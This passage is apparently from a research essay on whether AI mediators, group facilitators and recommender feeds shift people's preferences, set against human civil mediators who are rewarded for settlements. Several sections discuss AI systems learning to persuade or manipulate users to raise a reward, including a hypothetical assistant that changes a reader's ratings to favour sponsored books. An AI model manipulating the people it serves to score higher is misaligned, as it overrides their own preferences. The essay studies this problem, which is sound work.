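| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three than for the first two, and views on Brexit didn't move. Conformity to the majority doesn't easily explain the asylum result, because most participants didn't hold that view at the start. Again, the researchers found no link between the slant of the statements and the direction groups moved. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so nobody knows whether the same people would have moved the same way by talking to each other, as people do in a Deliberative Poll.

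### Endorsement without a change of mind

Participants reported less change in their views than the endorsements suggest. When asked after each discussion, they said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 per cent of cases and hadn't changed in 60.3 per cent. Yet in 66.6 per cent of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought.

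Those figures must overlap, so in at least 27 per cent of cases someone reported no change of view and still preferred the group's statement to their own. Perhaps the statement was clearer, or included a point they agreed with but hadn't thought to make. They may also have changed their view without noticing. In any of these cases, a developer who counted endorsements as changed minds would overestimate how many people believed they had changed.

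The position ratings also mix preferences with beliefs. Somebody who agrees that "taxes are too high" expresses both a wish and a belief about what taxes do, so a changed rating could reflect a preference shift, a corrected belief or both. Participants gave the second rating at the end of the same session, so the ratings don't show whether the change lasted.

Participants who strongly endorsed the final statement also moved further towards the others' original views. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground helps people shift their perspective. It could equally be that people already moving towards the group's view liked the statement more.

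### An effect, but no demonstrated incentive

The researchers rewarded the machine for endorsement, never for changing anyone's position. Their experiments show that a machine built to find agreement affected people's reported views, but not that it learned to do so because this raised its score.

The machine has few ways to benefit from influencing people. It selects each statement by predicting how people will rank it, given what they have already written, and doesn't account for later rounds. It therefore doesn't choose the first statement to make people more receptive to the second.

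The training data could still have taught the models to persuade, though in a more limited way. Earlier participants ranked statements after reading them, so a statement that won readers over as they read would have ranked higher, and the models would have learned to favour similar ones. This resembles final reward, except that the persuasion has to happen within a paragraph or so. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether more training on endorsement produces larger changes in position. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the machine's training to see how this affected endorsement, and the same comparison could be made for changes in position.

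Critics have mostly raised other concerns. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues partly agree, conceding that people who deal privately with a mediator miss non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships with other participants.

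Tessler and colleagues also consider whether agreement is worth seeking. They argue that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process even if they don't share every view in it. This is a good defence of the statements, and the kind of agreement it describes is close to a compromise. But it doesn't justify the changes in people's positions, because such an agreement wouldn't require them.

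The machine doesn't check facts either, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues recommend using it only within a larger process that selects a balanced group of participants. They note that other deliberative processes include expert testimony, which theirs did not.

### The same agreement, but different donations

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work had tested how well language models perform in deliberation, despite much speculation. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) added a large test in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, in which people talked directly to each other in a chat with an AI facilitator.

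Their 879 participants worked in groups of three to decide how to divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, everyone privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it with the group for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. The first study compared facilitators built on three different language models. The second, with 675 people, compared two styles of facilitator with no facilitator. One style summarised the discussion, and the other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons. The researchers instructed both to stay neutral.

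| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion (0–100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Human messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

Consensus rose by about 29 points without a facilitator, and neither facilitator style made a statistically significant difference. The facilitators had little room to raise consensus further, because at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement.

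At the end, participants said they preferred the rounds with a facilitator, and many said it had made the discussion more inclusive. But they had felt no more heard in those rounds, and messages were divided about as unevenly among group members as in the rounds without one. A developer who trained a facilitator on answers to the final question would reward it for something that didn't show up in the ratings after each round.

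The facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Consensus scores can't show a change like this, because if all three members lower their figure for a charity by five points, they are as far apart as before.

Parisi and colleagues think repetition may explain it. When a facilitator restates the splits that people have proposed, an unusual suggestion can seem more legitimate and give the group a number to start from. No one had rewarded the facilitators for directing money away from women's organisations, so if this explanation is right, the influence was accidental.

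The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and they chose the size of the study to detect changes in consensus. They made 18 comparisons, across nine charities and two facilitators, and about one of those would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. The results for the Global Fund for Women passed at 0.1 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for them. However, the analysis compared people's final allocations without subtracting their first ones, so some of the gap could reflect what the groups wanted before they met a facilitator, or which other charities they had to choose from. The researchers had collected the first allocations, so a comparison of changes is possible.

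Even that comparison wouldn't establish a preference shift, because the researchers had told participants that groups with more consensus would have more influence over the final donations. Someone who wanted to give 60 per cent to housing for orphans might therefore enter 40 to match the others, while still preferring 60. People also changed their allocations almost as much without a facilitator as with one. The average movement on the study's scale was 14.7 without a facilitator, compared with 15.9 and 15.4 for the two facilitation styles.

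### A dispute scored by what people first wanted

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) used a more heated conflict than dividing a charity budget. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived, and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a negative review of the other. 164 people played the seller, and an AI always played the buyer, so only one side of each dispute had real preferences to change.

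Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four aims: refusing a refund, getting the buyer's review removed, keeping their own review up and receiving an apology. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 by achieving the aims they had given the most points. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, untrained people mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. The AI and human mediators could see each side's points.

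Hale and Gratch used initial-preference scoring, rating every settlement by the points the parties had assigned beforehand. A higher combined score must therefore come from a better settlement, often through logrolling. For example, the buyer gave 57 points to a refund and 14 to keeping the buyer's review up, while the average seller gave 39 to refusing the refund and 30 to removing that review. If the seller gives a refund in exchange for the review's removal, they gain a combined 87 points on these two issues, compared with 53 if the seller keeps the money and the review stays up.

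The AI mediators suggested such trades at 38 per cent of their opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. When the two sides had very different priorities, disputes with an AI mediator also tended to produce a higher combined score than those with a human one, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch did not compare these scores with those from disputes without a mediator, so the AI may have raised the scores or the untrained humans may have lowered them.

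The parties walked away without a deal in 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages, and their average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model assigned these scores, and its ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings of anger and hardly at all with those of fear or sadness. Calming someone down may make them readier to accept a trade, though it doesn't change their preferences.

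Hale and Gratch also asked the participants to state their preferences again afterwards. The average rank correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.58, where 1 would mean that the order hadn't changed. If that figure is an average across sellers who each ranked four aims, the typical seller changed the order about as much as swapping the first aim with the second and the third with the fourth, which gives a correlation of 0.6.

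This is a considerable change, but the paper doesn't break the average down by type of mediator, so it is unclear whether having an AI mediator affected how much sellers changed. The cause of the change is also unclear. A seller who had to give a refund might decide afterwards that the money never mattered much. Another might discover during the argument how much the apology meant to them. Others may have divided the 100 points carelessly both times.

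The study could help separate these explanations. The disputes without a mediator provide a no-action baseline for the effect of mediation. Sellers also entered their points twice before the dispute began, once in a survey and again on the chat platform. Unless they copied their first answers, the differences between the two entries would show how much answers vary when nothing has happened to change them.

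### A facilitator that wrote its own rules

The facilitators in those last two studies followed instructions that people had written. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), other language models built up a written rulebook for the facilitator from scratch, using human conversations and feedback. The researchers didn't retrain the facilitator's underlying model.

To collect material, they recruited 432 people in groups of three. Each group discussed a policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity, with a facilitator that followed expert-written instructions. One model drew lessons from the transcripts and the participants' ratings, comments and results. Another used those lessons to add, change and delete rules in the rulebook. A third acted as a judge, comparing what the facilitator would do at a given moment under the new and previous versions without knowing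 which was which. After 30 rounds of revision, the rulebook had 53 rules.

The facilitator was therefore optimised mainly for the judge's opinion. The judge had to pick the response that a thoughtful human observer would prefer, and Liu and colleagues had adjusted its criteria until it agreed well with a panel of 20 people. It was given only the conversation up to that point, not how the discussion ended or whether anyone changed their mind. This setup left the facilitator little incentive to influence people gradually over a conversation.

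The lessons are a less direct route, because they draw on how satisfied people were and whether they agreed. The researchers' instructions for this step also favoured agreement. When a participant makes a generous concession, the researchers advise the facilitator to "lock in the agreement" and not to make the group reconsider options it has rejected.

Some of the resulting rules protect people who give way. One requires the facilitator to challenge concessions made early in a session and ask for the person's original reasons, so that the agreement doesn't result from social pressure. Another forbids numerical examples because they can act as anchors, which is close to the problem that Parisi and colleagues suspected. But when one participant's demands are blocking a deal, a third rule requires the facilitator to restate what the group will lose without an agreement. That puts pressure on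 the holdout, whether their reasons are good or bad.

Liu and colleagues then tested the rulebook on 462 new people. The facilitator sent 25 per cent fewer messages with the rulebook than with the expert-written instructions, and average ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. The share of groups that chose a charity unanimously fell from 88.2 to 83.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers ran the two studies one after the other instead of assigning groups at random, and participants in the second began with a lower opinion of AI facilitators.

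They measured changes in opinion directly only in the policy discussions, which were about live facial recognition by police and work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. In both studies, participants moved an average of 0.15 points towards supporting the policy on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues mention this in their ethics statement as a sign that people's stances barely moved. But larger movements in opposite directions can partly cancel out. The average would be 0.15 if 15 per cent of people moved up a point and nobody else moved, but also if 40 per cent moved up a point and 25 per cent moved down one. Every group had a facilitator, so it isn't clear how much people would have moved without one.

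In the other tasks, participants recorded their preferences beforehand but didn't answer the same questions again. In the negotiation, each person privately stated their ideal share and the lowest they would accept. Afterwards, they recorded the agreed split and how satisfied they were with it. In one group, everyone wanted a three-way split of $10, but the facilitator pointed out that only whole dollars were allowed, so one person would get $4 and the others $3 each. One participant then offered to take $2 and let the other two have $4 each, and they agreed when the facilitator checked with them. The participant may have been generous, eager to finish or worried about being left out. Asking again for their ideal share would have shown whether they still wanted more.

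### Separating compromise from preference shift

An experiment could combine features of these studies to test whether a mediator changes what people want. Suppose researchers recruit pairs of people who disagree about how to divide money between two charities. Everyone first reads the same facts about both charities, so that later changes are less likely to come from new information. Each person then privately divides a sum between the charities. The researchers pick some of these choices by lottery and carry them out exactly, which gives people a reason to answer honestly and no reason to match their partner.

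Each pair then negotiates over a separate joint fund. Afterwards, both people make the private choice again with new money. If Maya first gives 80 per cent to housing, agrees to give it 50 per cent of the joint fund and then gives it 80 per cent again in private, she has compromised. If she gives it 50 per cent in the second private choice, her preference has probably shifted. Questions about the facts would help to rule out a change in her beliefs as the explanation.

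Across many people, the researchers could estimate how far private choices follow the joint decision:

$$q_i-p_i=a+b\,(g_i-p'_i)+\text{error}$$

Here $p_i$ is person $i$'s first private choice, $q_i$ is their private choice afterwards, and $g_i$ is the division their pair agreed on. If $b$ is 0, people's private choices don't follow the joint decision at all, as would happen under pure compromise. If $b$ is 1, they adopt it completely.

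The term $p'_i$ is a second recording of the original choice, made before the negotiation. Without it, careless answers would look like preference shifts. If Maya wants to give 80 per cent but enters 90 by mistake, her later answer of 80 would look like a move towards the joint figure of 50. Using separate recordings on the two sides of the equation keeps one mistake from affecting both.

To test for an incentive as well as an effect, the researchers would randomly assign pairs to three conditions. The first has no mediator. The second has a mediator trained to maximise the parties' satisfaction at the end, which is current-preference scoring. The third has the same mediator, trained instead on how well the joint decision matches the parties' first private choices. If $b$ is higher in the second condition than in the third, the difference comes from the mediator's reward. This comparison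 would probably understate the reward's effect, because each person's veto gives even the third mediator some incentive to persuade them.

The researchers could also record how committed each person is to their first choice, as Liu and colleagues did in their charity task. They could then check whether the mediator directs its arguments at the less committed person, and whether it does so more often when its reward depends on final satisfaction.

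An experiment of this kind would be large but feasible. Parisi and colleagues planned their second study to detect an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two conditions, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, researchers would need about 390 pairs in each. Three conditions would need about 2,350 people, fewer than half as many as took part in the Habermas Machine experiments. The satisfaction-trained mediator might learn to manipulate real people, so the researchers would need to keep the stakes low and tell participants afterwards what the experiment was testing. A month after the negotiation, but before telling them, the researchers could offer everyone the private choice again to see whether any change had lasted.

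## Human mediators who are rewarded for settlements

Courts, lawyers and insurers have judged human mediators by their settlements for decades. *Civil Case Mediations* (Wall and Chan-Serafin, 2009) puts the number of civil cases mediated in the United States at about 250,000 a year. In a typical case, a plaintiff wants money for an injury and a defendant, often backed by an insurer, wants to pay less or nothing. If they don't agree, the case goes to trial.

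A mediator can't impose an outcome. Florida's statute, quoted in course notes from the Broward County Bar Association (2019), describes a mediator as a neutral person who helps the parties reach a "mutually acceptable and voluntary agreement" and leaves the decision to them. Either party can therefore block a settlement, so a mediator who wants one has a reason to try to change the mind of whoever is holding out.

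### What a mediator gains from a settlement

Courts took up mediation partly to reduce their caseloads. In *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation*, Welsh (2001) describes how advocates of mediation promised savings of time and money to judges with too many cases. Judges complained openly about delay and expense, which is good evidence that caseloads were a motive. Few litigants chose mediation when it was optional, so some courts began ordering it. Evidence that it saved time or money is mixed. In North Carolina, mediation shortened the median contested case by about seven weeks, but a RAND study of federal courts found no significant savings of time or money.

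Wall and Kressel (2017) provide more direct evidence of what mediators want. In *Mediator Thinking in Civil Cases*, they followed ten mediators through two cases each and asked them at intervals what they were thinking. According to a summary in *Conscious and Unconscious Thinking in Mediators*, by Yates, Shack and colleagues, all ten wanted a settlement and satisfied clients, and most also wanted repeat business. All ten tried to lower their clients' aspirations. The sample is small, and Wall and Kressel warn that mediators often describe their own work inaccurately.

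Mediators get most of their repeat business from lawyers and insurers. For *Mediation in the World of Commercial Dispute Litigation*, Trueman interviewed 43 litigators, 19 mediators and 10 people who manage claims for insurers and other large institutions, most of whom he already knew. The litigators were reluctant to try a mediator they didn't know. One mediator, who had settled many cases with the same group of lawyers, said everyone involved knew what such cases were worth. Somebody injured in a car accident will probably never choose a mediator again, but the insurer may need one next month. A mediator who wants satisfied clients may therefore protect the insurer better than the plaintiff.

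Fees reward settlement less directly. Under the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, a professional code revised in 2005, a mediator shouldn't accept a fee that depends on the result, so mediators profit from a settlement mainly through later bookings, which a high settlement rate may help attract. Geoff Sharp, a mediator, admitted on Mediate.com that he used his rate to market himself, although it made him uneasy and he thought he might stop. He wondered whether mediators who refused were at a disadvantage.

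None of these sources shows how much the rewards change what mediators do. To measure this, researchers would have to compare mediators who gain from settlements with similar mediators who don't.

### From the first meeting to the signature

Before the parties meet, many mediators collect information about the case and form an idea of where it might settle. The session often begins with everyone in one room. The mediator then separates the two sides and goes back and forth between them in private meetings called *caucuses*. Neither side hears what the mediator tells the other.

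Mediators use these meetings differently. *Trashing, Bashing, and Hashing It Out* (Alfini, 1991) describes three styles, based on interviews in Florida. Trashers pick apart each side's case, bashers press the parties on their opening figures, and hashers let the parties talk the problem through. Welsh cites Alfini's finding that trashers discourage the parties from speaking to each other and move quickly to caucuses.

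In a caucus, the mediator may start *pressing*, which Wall and Kressel define as pointing out the weaknesses of a client's case and the strengths of the opponent's, and emphasising the risk, pain and cost of a trial. Three of the ten mediators they studied did this extensively and three did it very little. Wall and Chan-Serafin give an example from a case about a head-on collision that had severely injured a man and his child. The mediator expected a high demand and had already looked up the awards in similar cases. When the man asked for $600,000, the mediator told him that those awards were much lower.

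The mediator then looks for concessions, round by round. *Friendly Persuasion in Civil Case Mediations* (Wall and Chan-Serafin, 2014) describes mediators who move the parties towards agreement with a series of nudges. Some lawyers admire this skill. A few told Trueman about a mediator who calls the other side's arguments crazy, asks some pointed questions about their own case and leaves the room. They realise only after he has left that he is manipulating them too.

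James Coben, a law professor and mediator, described less open methods in a 2000 article, reprinted in the EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a packet of readings for a federal court's ethics event in New York. A mediator may exaggerate progress early in the day to keep people talking, then may warn of stalemate when a deal is close to get the last concession. At one training event, Coben was stunned by how many mediators approved of encouraging parties to skip lunch to keep the pressure on. He calls such methods manipulation even when the mediator means well.

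Most of these techniques change something other than what a party wants.

| What the mediator does | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Cites lower awards in similar cases | Beliefs about what a court would do |
| Stresses the cost and pain of a trial | Beliefs about the alternative to settling |
| Tells a party that its goal is unrealistic | What the party expects to get |
| Exaggerates progress or the risk of stalemate | Beliefs, possibly false ones |
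| Encourages people to work through lunch | How long they hold out |
| Restates a demand in broader terms | What the party asks for, and perhaps what it wants |

Restating a demand, or *reframing*, is the most likely of these to shift a party's preferences. In one of Coben's examples, an employee insists that the company fire the person who harassed her, and the mediator restates this as a wish for "consequences for unacceptable workplace behavior". If she only wanted the company to take her seriously, the mediator has uncovered the interest behind her demand, as Follett did with the window. But she may have wanted him fired, and come to want less after hearing the milder version all day.

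The American Arbitration Association's *Best Practice for Mediators* says that experienced mediators help parties reconsider risk, fairness and possibility. Risk and possibility are matters of belief, but fairness is closer to preference, because a plaintiff who comes to see $100,000 as fair compensation may stop wanting more.

### What observers saw in 62 cases

Wall and Chan-Serafin's 2009 study is unusual because the researchers watched real mediations, including the private meetings. They observed 62 cases in two cities. The mediators were 21 lawyers and eight judges, who had mediated an average of 606 cases each. An observer stayed with the mediator throughout and recorded what the mediator and both sides said, each demand, and the result. Trained researchers then coded the statements.

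More than half of the cases settled, but the rate varied by type of dispute. It was 89 per cent for liability claims such as falls and faulty products, 75 per cent for medical malpractice, 69 per cent for motor accidents, 50 per cent for employment cases and only 10 per cent for contract cases. A mediator could therefore raise their settlement rate considerably by choosing the types of case that settle most often.

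Mediators pressed both sides whenever they stated high goals, and pressed plaintiffs harder than defendants. But the researchers couldn't detect any effect of the mediators' behaviour on whether cases settled. When they reread the transcripts, they judged that the mediator had made no difference in 27 cases. Ten of those stalled immediately, for instance because a plaintiff refused to concede anything, and in the other 17 the two sides moved quickly toward agreement on their own. In the remaining 35 cases the mediator influenced the parties, but was sometimes reacting to them.

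Jeri Kagel, a trial consultant who replied to the study, objected that it didn't define terms such as "aggressive tactics" or say when in the session the mediators used them. The study was written up as a short article for practitioners, so its coding is hard to assess.

A larger study of 100 civil cases, *The effects of neutral, evaluative, and pressing mediator strategies* (Wall, Dunne and Chan-Serafin, 2011), found clearer differences. Neutral mediators, who carried offers back and forth without judging them, got agreement in 28 per cent of cases. Mediators who pressed the parties got it in 57 per cent, and evaluative mediators, who gave a balanced analysis of each side's strengths and weaknesses, got it in 69 per cent.

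The low figure for neutral mediators may partly reflect difficult cases. In the 2009 study, mediators in contract and employment disputes often got stuck or impatient and told the parties just to exchange numbers. If coders counted that as neutral, the neutral strategy would look worse than it is.

*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association and found no technique with consistent effects. Pressing the parties usually either increased settlements or made no difference, but in some studies it was associated with fewer settlements. Cause and effect are hard to separate. In a study of community disputes, for example, the researchers thought stubborn parties had both provoked the pressure and prevented agreement.

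Asking the parties for their own suggestions generally increased settlements, and none of the studies reported harm from it. A mediator who cares only about settling therefore has no clear reason to prefer pressing the parties. Mediators may still do so out of habit, since nine of the ten mediators in Wall and Kressel's study worked the same way whatever the situation.

### Does pressure fall on whoever is easier to move?

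Wall and Chan-Serafin describe a cycle in which plaintiffs usually concede more than defendants, so mediators come to expect this and press plaintiffs harder, which brings further concessions. This resembles the thermostat system's choice of A, because mediators direct their effort where it seems likely to achieve most.

There are other explanations. Kagel points out that plaintiffs have more room to move, because they can start as high as they like while defendants effectively start at zero. Mediators also pressed anyone with high goals, and a very high opening demand is likely to draw that pressure.

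Still, the defence is often harder to move during a session. Paul Scoptur, another consultant who replied to the study, says that defence representatives arrive with a limit set by a claims committee or adjuster, and perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of leeway. A plaintiff can change her mind on the spot. Delay is also harder on plaintiffs. Insurers earn interest on money they haven't paid out, while plaintiffs "have no safety net", as one hospital system's risk managers told Trueman. Stressing the pain of a trial therefore gives a mediator more leverage over the plaintiff than over the defence.

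The choice of mediator may matter too. In Scoptur's experience, many mediators are former judges or defence lawyers, and defendants accept very few plaintiffs' lawyers in the role.

In one study of smaller civil claims that Wissler reviewed, plaintiffs who saw their mediator as highly evaluative tended to rate the mediator and the process as less fair. Defendants showed no such link. Evidence from labour disputes is more mixed. In one study, mediators' attempts to change expectations were associated with more settlements in union negotiators' reports but not in managers' reports. Another study found the reverse.

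None of this establishes that mediators pick the easier target. Researchers would need to know how willing each side was to concede before the mediator spoke, but the concessions they recorded were partly a result of the mediator's pressure. Pressing one side aggressively can also backfire. Melissa Gomez, a jury consultant, has found that the party may decide the mediator is biased and stop listening.

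### Satisfaction and second thoughts

Wall, Dunne and Chan-Serafin found that when evaluating and pressing produced agreements, these tactics reduced the parties' satisfaction only modestly. Wall and Chan-Serafin then examined 50 settled cases to find out why the parties weren't more annoyed. They concluded that the mediators had first established their legitimacy, switched between assertive and neutral behaviour from round to round, moved the parties gradually and lowered the parties' aspirations. Lowering aspirations makes satisfaction hard to interpret. A plaintiff who would have been miserable with $60,000 in the morning may be pleased with it once she has learned to expect $50,000.

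In the studies Wissler reviewed, pressure and criticism nearly always either made no difference to the parties' views or were associated with worse opinions of the mediator, the process or the outcome. The follow-up evidence is more limited. In Maryland child custody cases, parents whose mediators were more directive were more likely to file hostile motions in court afterwards, but directiveness was unrelated to their satisfaction with the outcome six months later. People who spent longer in caucuses were also more likely to return to court to enforce an agreement. Returning to court may indicate regret, or it may mean that the other side broke its promises.

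The researchers asked about fairness, satisfaction and sometimes whether people understood their own needs better. These studies don't show whether anybody wanted something different afterwards. Welsh and Shestowsky write in *Lawyers' Client-Inclusive Negotiations* that we still know surprisingly little about how mediation compares with other procedures from the litigant's point of view.

Welsh describes one case of regret in detail. In 1995, a Texas police officer shot and killed Noel and Rebecca Allen's 17-year-old son. The Allens sued, and in 1998 they tried mediation with a mediator the defendants' lawyer had suggested. According to the Allens' own lawyer, the mediator repeatedly told them that they had "zero chance" of winning and that the case would destroy their family. They accepted an offer $10,000 below their demand, then changed their minds when they saw the written agreement.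 The mediator pressed them for another hour and a half, and they signed.

At about 11 that night, they called their lawyer to withdraw from the settlement. "We settled this case out of fear," Rebecca Allen told the judge. If their account is right, the mediator had worn them down and changed what they expected from a trial, but they still wanted the same thing.

### The case for correcting false hopes

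The Allens' mediator defended himself in court. He said he knew of no similar case in which the regional appeals court had upheld a win for the plaintiff, and that a mediator must point out the risks to both sides. If he was right about the law, his silence could have led the family to spend years on a hopeless case.

Many users of mediation want this kind of frankness. An ABA task force observed that a large percentage of lawyers and their clients in civil cases expect a mediator to analyse the case, though many others disapprove. The litigators in Trueman's study preferred strong-willed mediators who gave opinions, and some wanted help with clients who had unrealistic hopes.

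This defence depends on whether the mediator's estimate is accurate. Suppose a plaintiff thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of winning $600,000, and a trial would cost her $50,000. By her estimate, going to trial is worth $250,000 on average, so she rejects an offer of $150,000. The mediator persuades her that her chance is only 30 per cent. A trial now looks worth $130,000, so she accepts. Settling leaves her $20,000 better off on average if 30 per cent is right, but $100,000 worse off if her original estimate was right. The settlement rate rises by the same amount in both cases, and the plaintiff's wish for money hasn't changed.

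In private meetings, a mediator can make both sides too pessimistic, and neither hears what the other was told. Suppose the mediator also persuades the defendant that the plaintiff has a 70 per cent chance of winning. The defendant now expects to lose $420,000 on average, plus costs, and is willing to pay far more than the plaintiff's new minimum, so both sides are ready to settle. Trueman notes that usually nobody knows whether a mediator's opinion is accurate, and that accuracy may matter less than whether the case is resolved.

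### Rules and their limits

Under mediators' codes of ethics, the fundamental principle of mediation is *self-determination*, meaning that the parties control the decision. Welsh argues that the meaning of this term has narrowed. Early advocates expected the parties to speak for themselves, decide what counted as fair and invent their own solutions. In court programmes, lawyers often do most of this, and their clients choose from the resulting options.

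The codes give less guidance on how a mediator may influence the parties. Coben found that a set of standards for family mediators told them to prevent manipulation between the parties but didn't mention manipulation by the mediator. Florida prohibits mediators from misrepresenting material facts, and Minnesota prohibits false statements of fact or law. Those rules cover a mediator who invents a demand, but not one who recommends skipping lunch or mentions only the risks that make a deal look better. Coben doubts that regulation can catch subtle manipulation, and thinks people may best protect themselves by expecting it.

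The 2005 Model Standards tell mediators not to undermine self-determination because of pressure from courts or a desire for higher settlement rates or fees, but a court or client can still judge mediators by their settlement rates. A court could adopt broader measures of success. The Maryland Judiciary, for example, says that its District Court programme also aims to help people understand each other and take ownership of the solution.

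Mediators must also be impartial, but the penalties for bias can be light. In one Florida complaint that Welsh cites, a committee found probable cause that a mediator had shown bias, judged the violation minor and recommended a course in ethics and sensitivity.

A party's right to walk away offers more protection, as long as the party feels able to use it. In a Texas case, a defendant claimed that the mediator had refused to let him leave despite his chest pains and history of heart trouble. A lower court enforced the settlement without a trial, but an appeals court sent the case back for trial.

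Subtler pressure is harder to challenge. When people have accused judges of forcing them to settle, courts have generally found coercion only if the judge made outright threats or imposed penalties, and Welsh expects courts to treat mediators the same way. The federal judge in the Allens' case wrote that bullying by a mediator was unacceptable, but he criticised the Allens more strongly for trying to undo the agreement. A state court later held that the Allens had made a binding contract, but they hadn't raised the alleged coercion there.

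Welsh proposes a three-day cooling-off period, which the parties couldn't waive, before a mediated settlement becomes binding. The Allens would have been free to withdraw. Mediators would also gain less from pressuring parties, because a settlement that collapsed within three days wouldn't count as a success. The rule would help people who signed because they were tired or frightened. It would do less for a plaintiff who, three days later, still believed a mistaken estimate of her chances.

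## Feeds and assistants that serve users and businesses at once

A feed that shows an advert after every five posts is a compromise between users, who would like fewer adverts, and advertisers, who would like more. It doesn't change what either side wants. Most commercial feeds and a growing number of AI assistants face this conflict because they have to satisfy both the people who use them and the businesses that pay for them.

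In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) describes a user who wants calm music while she works but finds a favourite singer hard to turn off. The music service earns more the longer she listens. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for 40 minutes and calm music for 20. If she accepts whatever comes on, the service plays the singer. In Shirali's model, she can stop this by refusing the singer more than half the time, but each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so refusing is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. The algorithm steers less patient users towards its own objective. A button for signalling disinterest would make it easier for her to change what the service plays.

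Shirali assumes that the listener's interests stay fixed throughout a session. If the listener instead came to want to hear the singer while working, the conflict would disappear. She would be content, and the service would get its 40 minutes.

The thermostat arithmetic also applies to selling. Suppose an assistant's score is the reader's rating of the book she picks, plus 3 points if a sponsor has paid to promote it. She would rate a biography 8 and a sponsored thriller 4. The biography scores 8 and the thriller 7, so the assistant recommends the biography. But if it can raise her rating of the thriller to 8 with effort that takes 2 points off its score, the thriller scores 9. An assistant that earned points only for sponsored sales could also lower her rating of the biography until she preferred the thriller, even though she would still rate the thriller only 4.

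The user is probably often the easier party to change, since a feed reaches her many times a day and the advertiser has a fixed product. Dean and colleagues point out that recommender systems influence what creators make, so a feed could also ease the conflict by getting creators to produce what viewers already want.

Showing that real products shift people's preferences in this way requires evidence for three separate claims: that the system can shift preferences, that it does so in ordinary use, and that its objective causes the shift.

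### Switching a feed off, and switching it on

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to replace consenting users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, views on issues and hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

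In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept Facebook's feed algorithm but made it show fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Among 23,377 users, the treatment cut the share of such content from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent for three months. It had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. This may be because political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical American user saw. People also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts that remained, as we would expect if their appetite for them hadn't changed.

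Both studies altered the feeds of existing Facebook users. If a feed has already changed someone, removing it may not reverse the change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks.

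Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

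The difference seems to come partly from whom people followed. The algorithm promoted posts by political activists and demoted news organisations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would then also have appeared in their chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

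The results from X and Facebook conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different outcomes and 0.12 is about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Together, the results suggest that a feed can modestly affect people who are new to it, and that removing it from established users is a poor way to detect that effect.

Some of the views that shifted on X were closer to beliefs than to preferences. Opinions about the war in Ukraine, for example, depend on what a person thinks is happening there. The shift of 0.11 standard deviations in how people ranked policy priorities is better evidence of a change in what they wanted from government.

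### Feeds that researchers re-ranked

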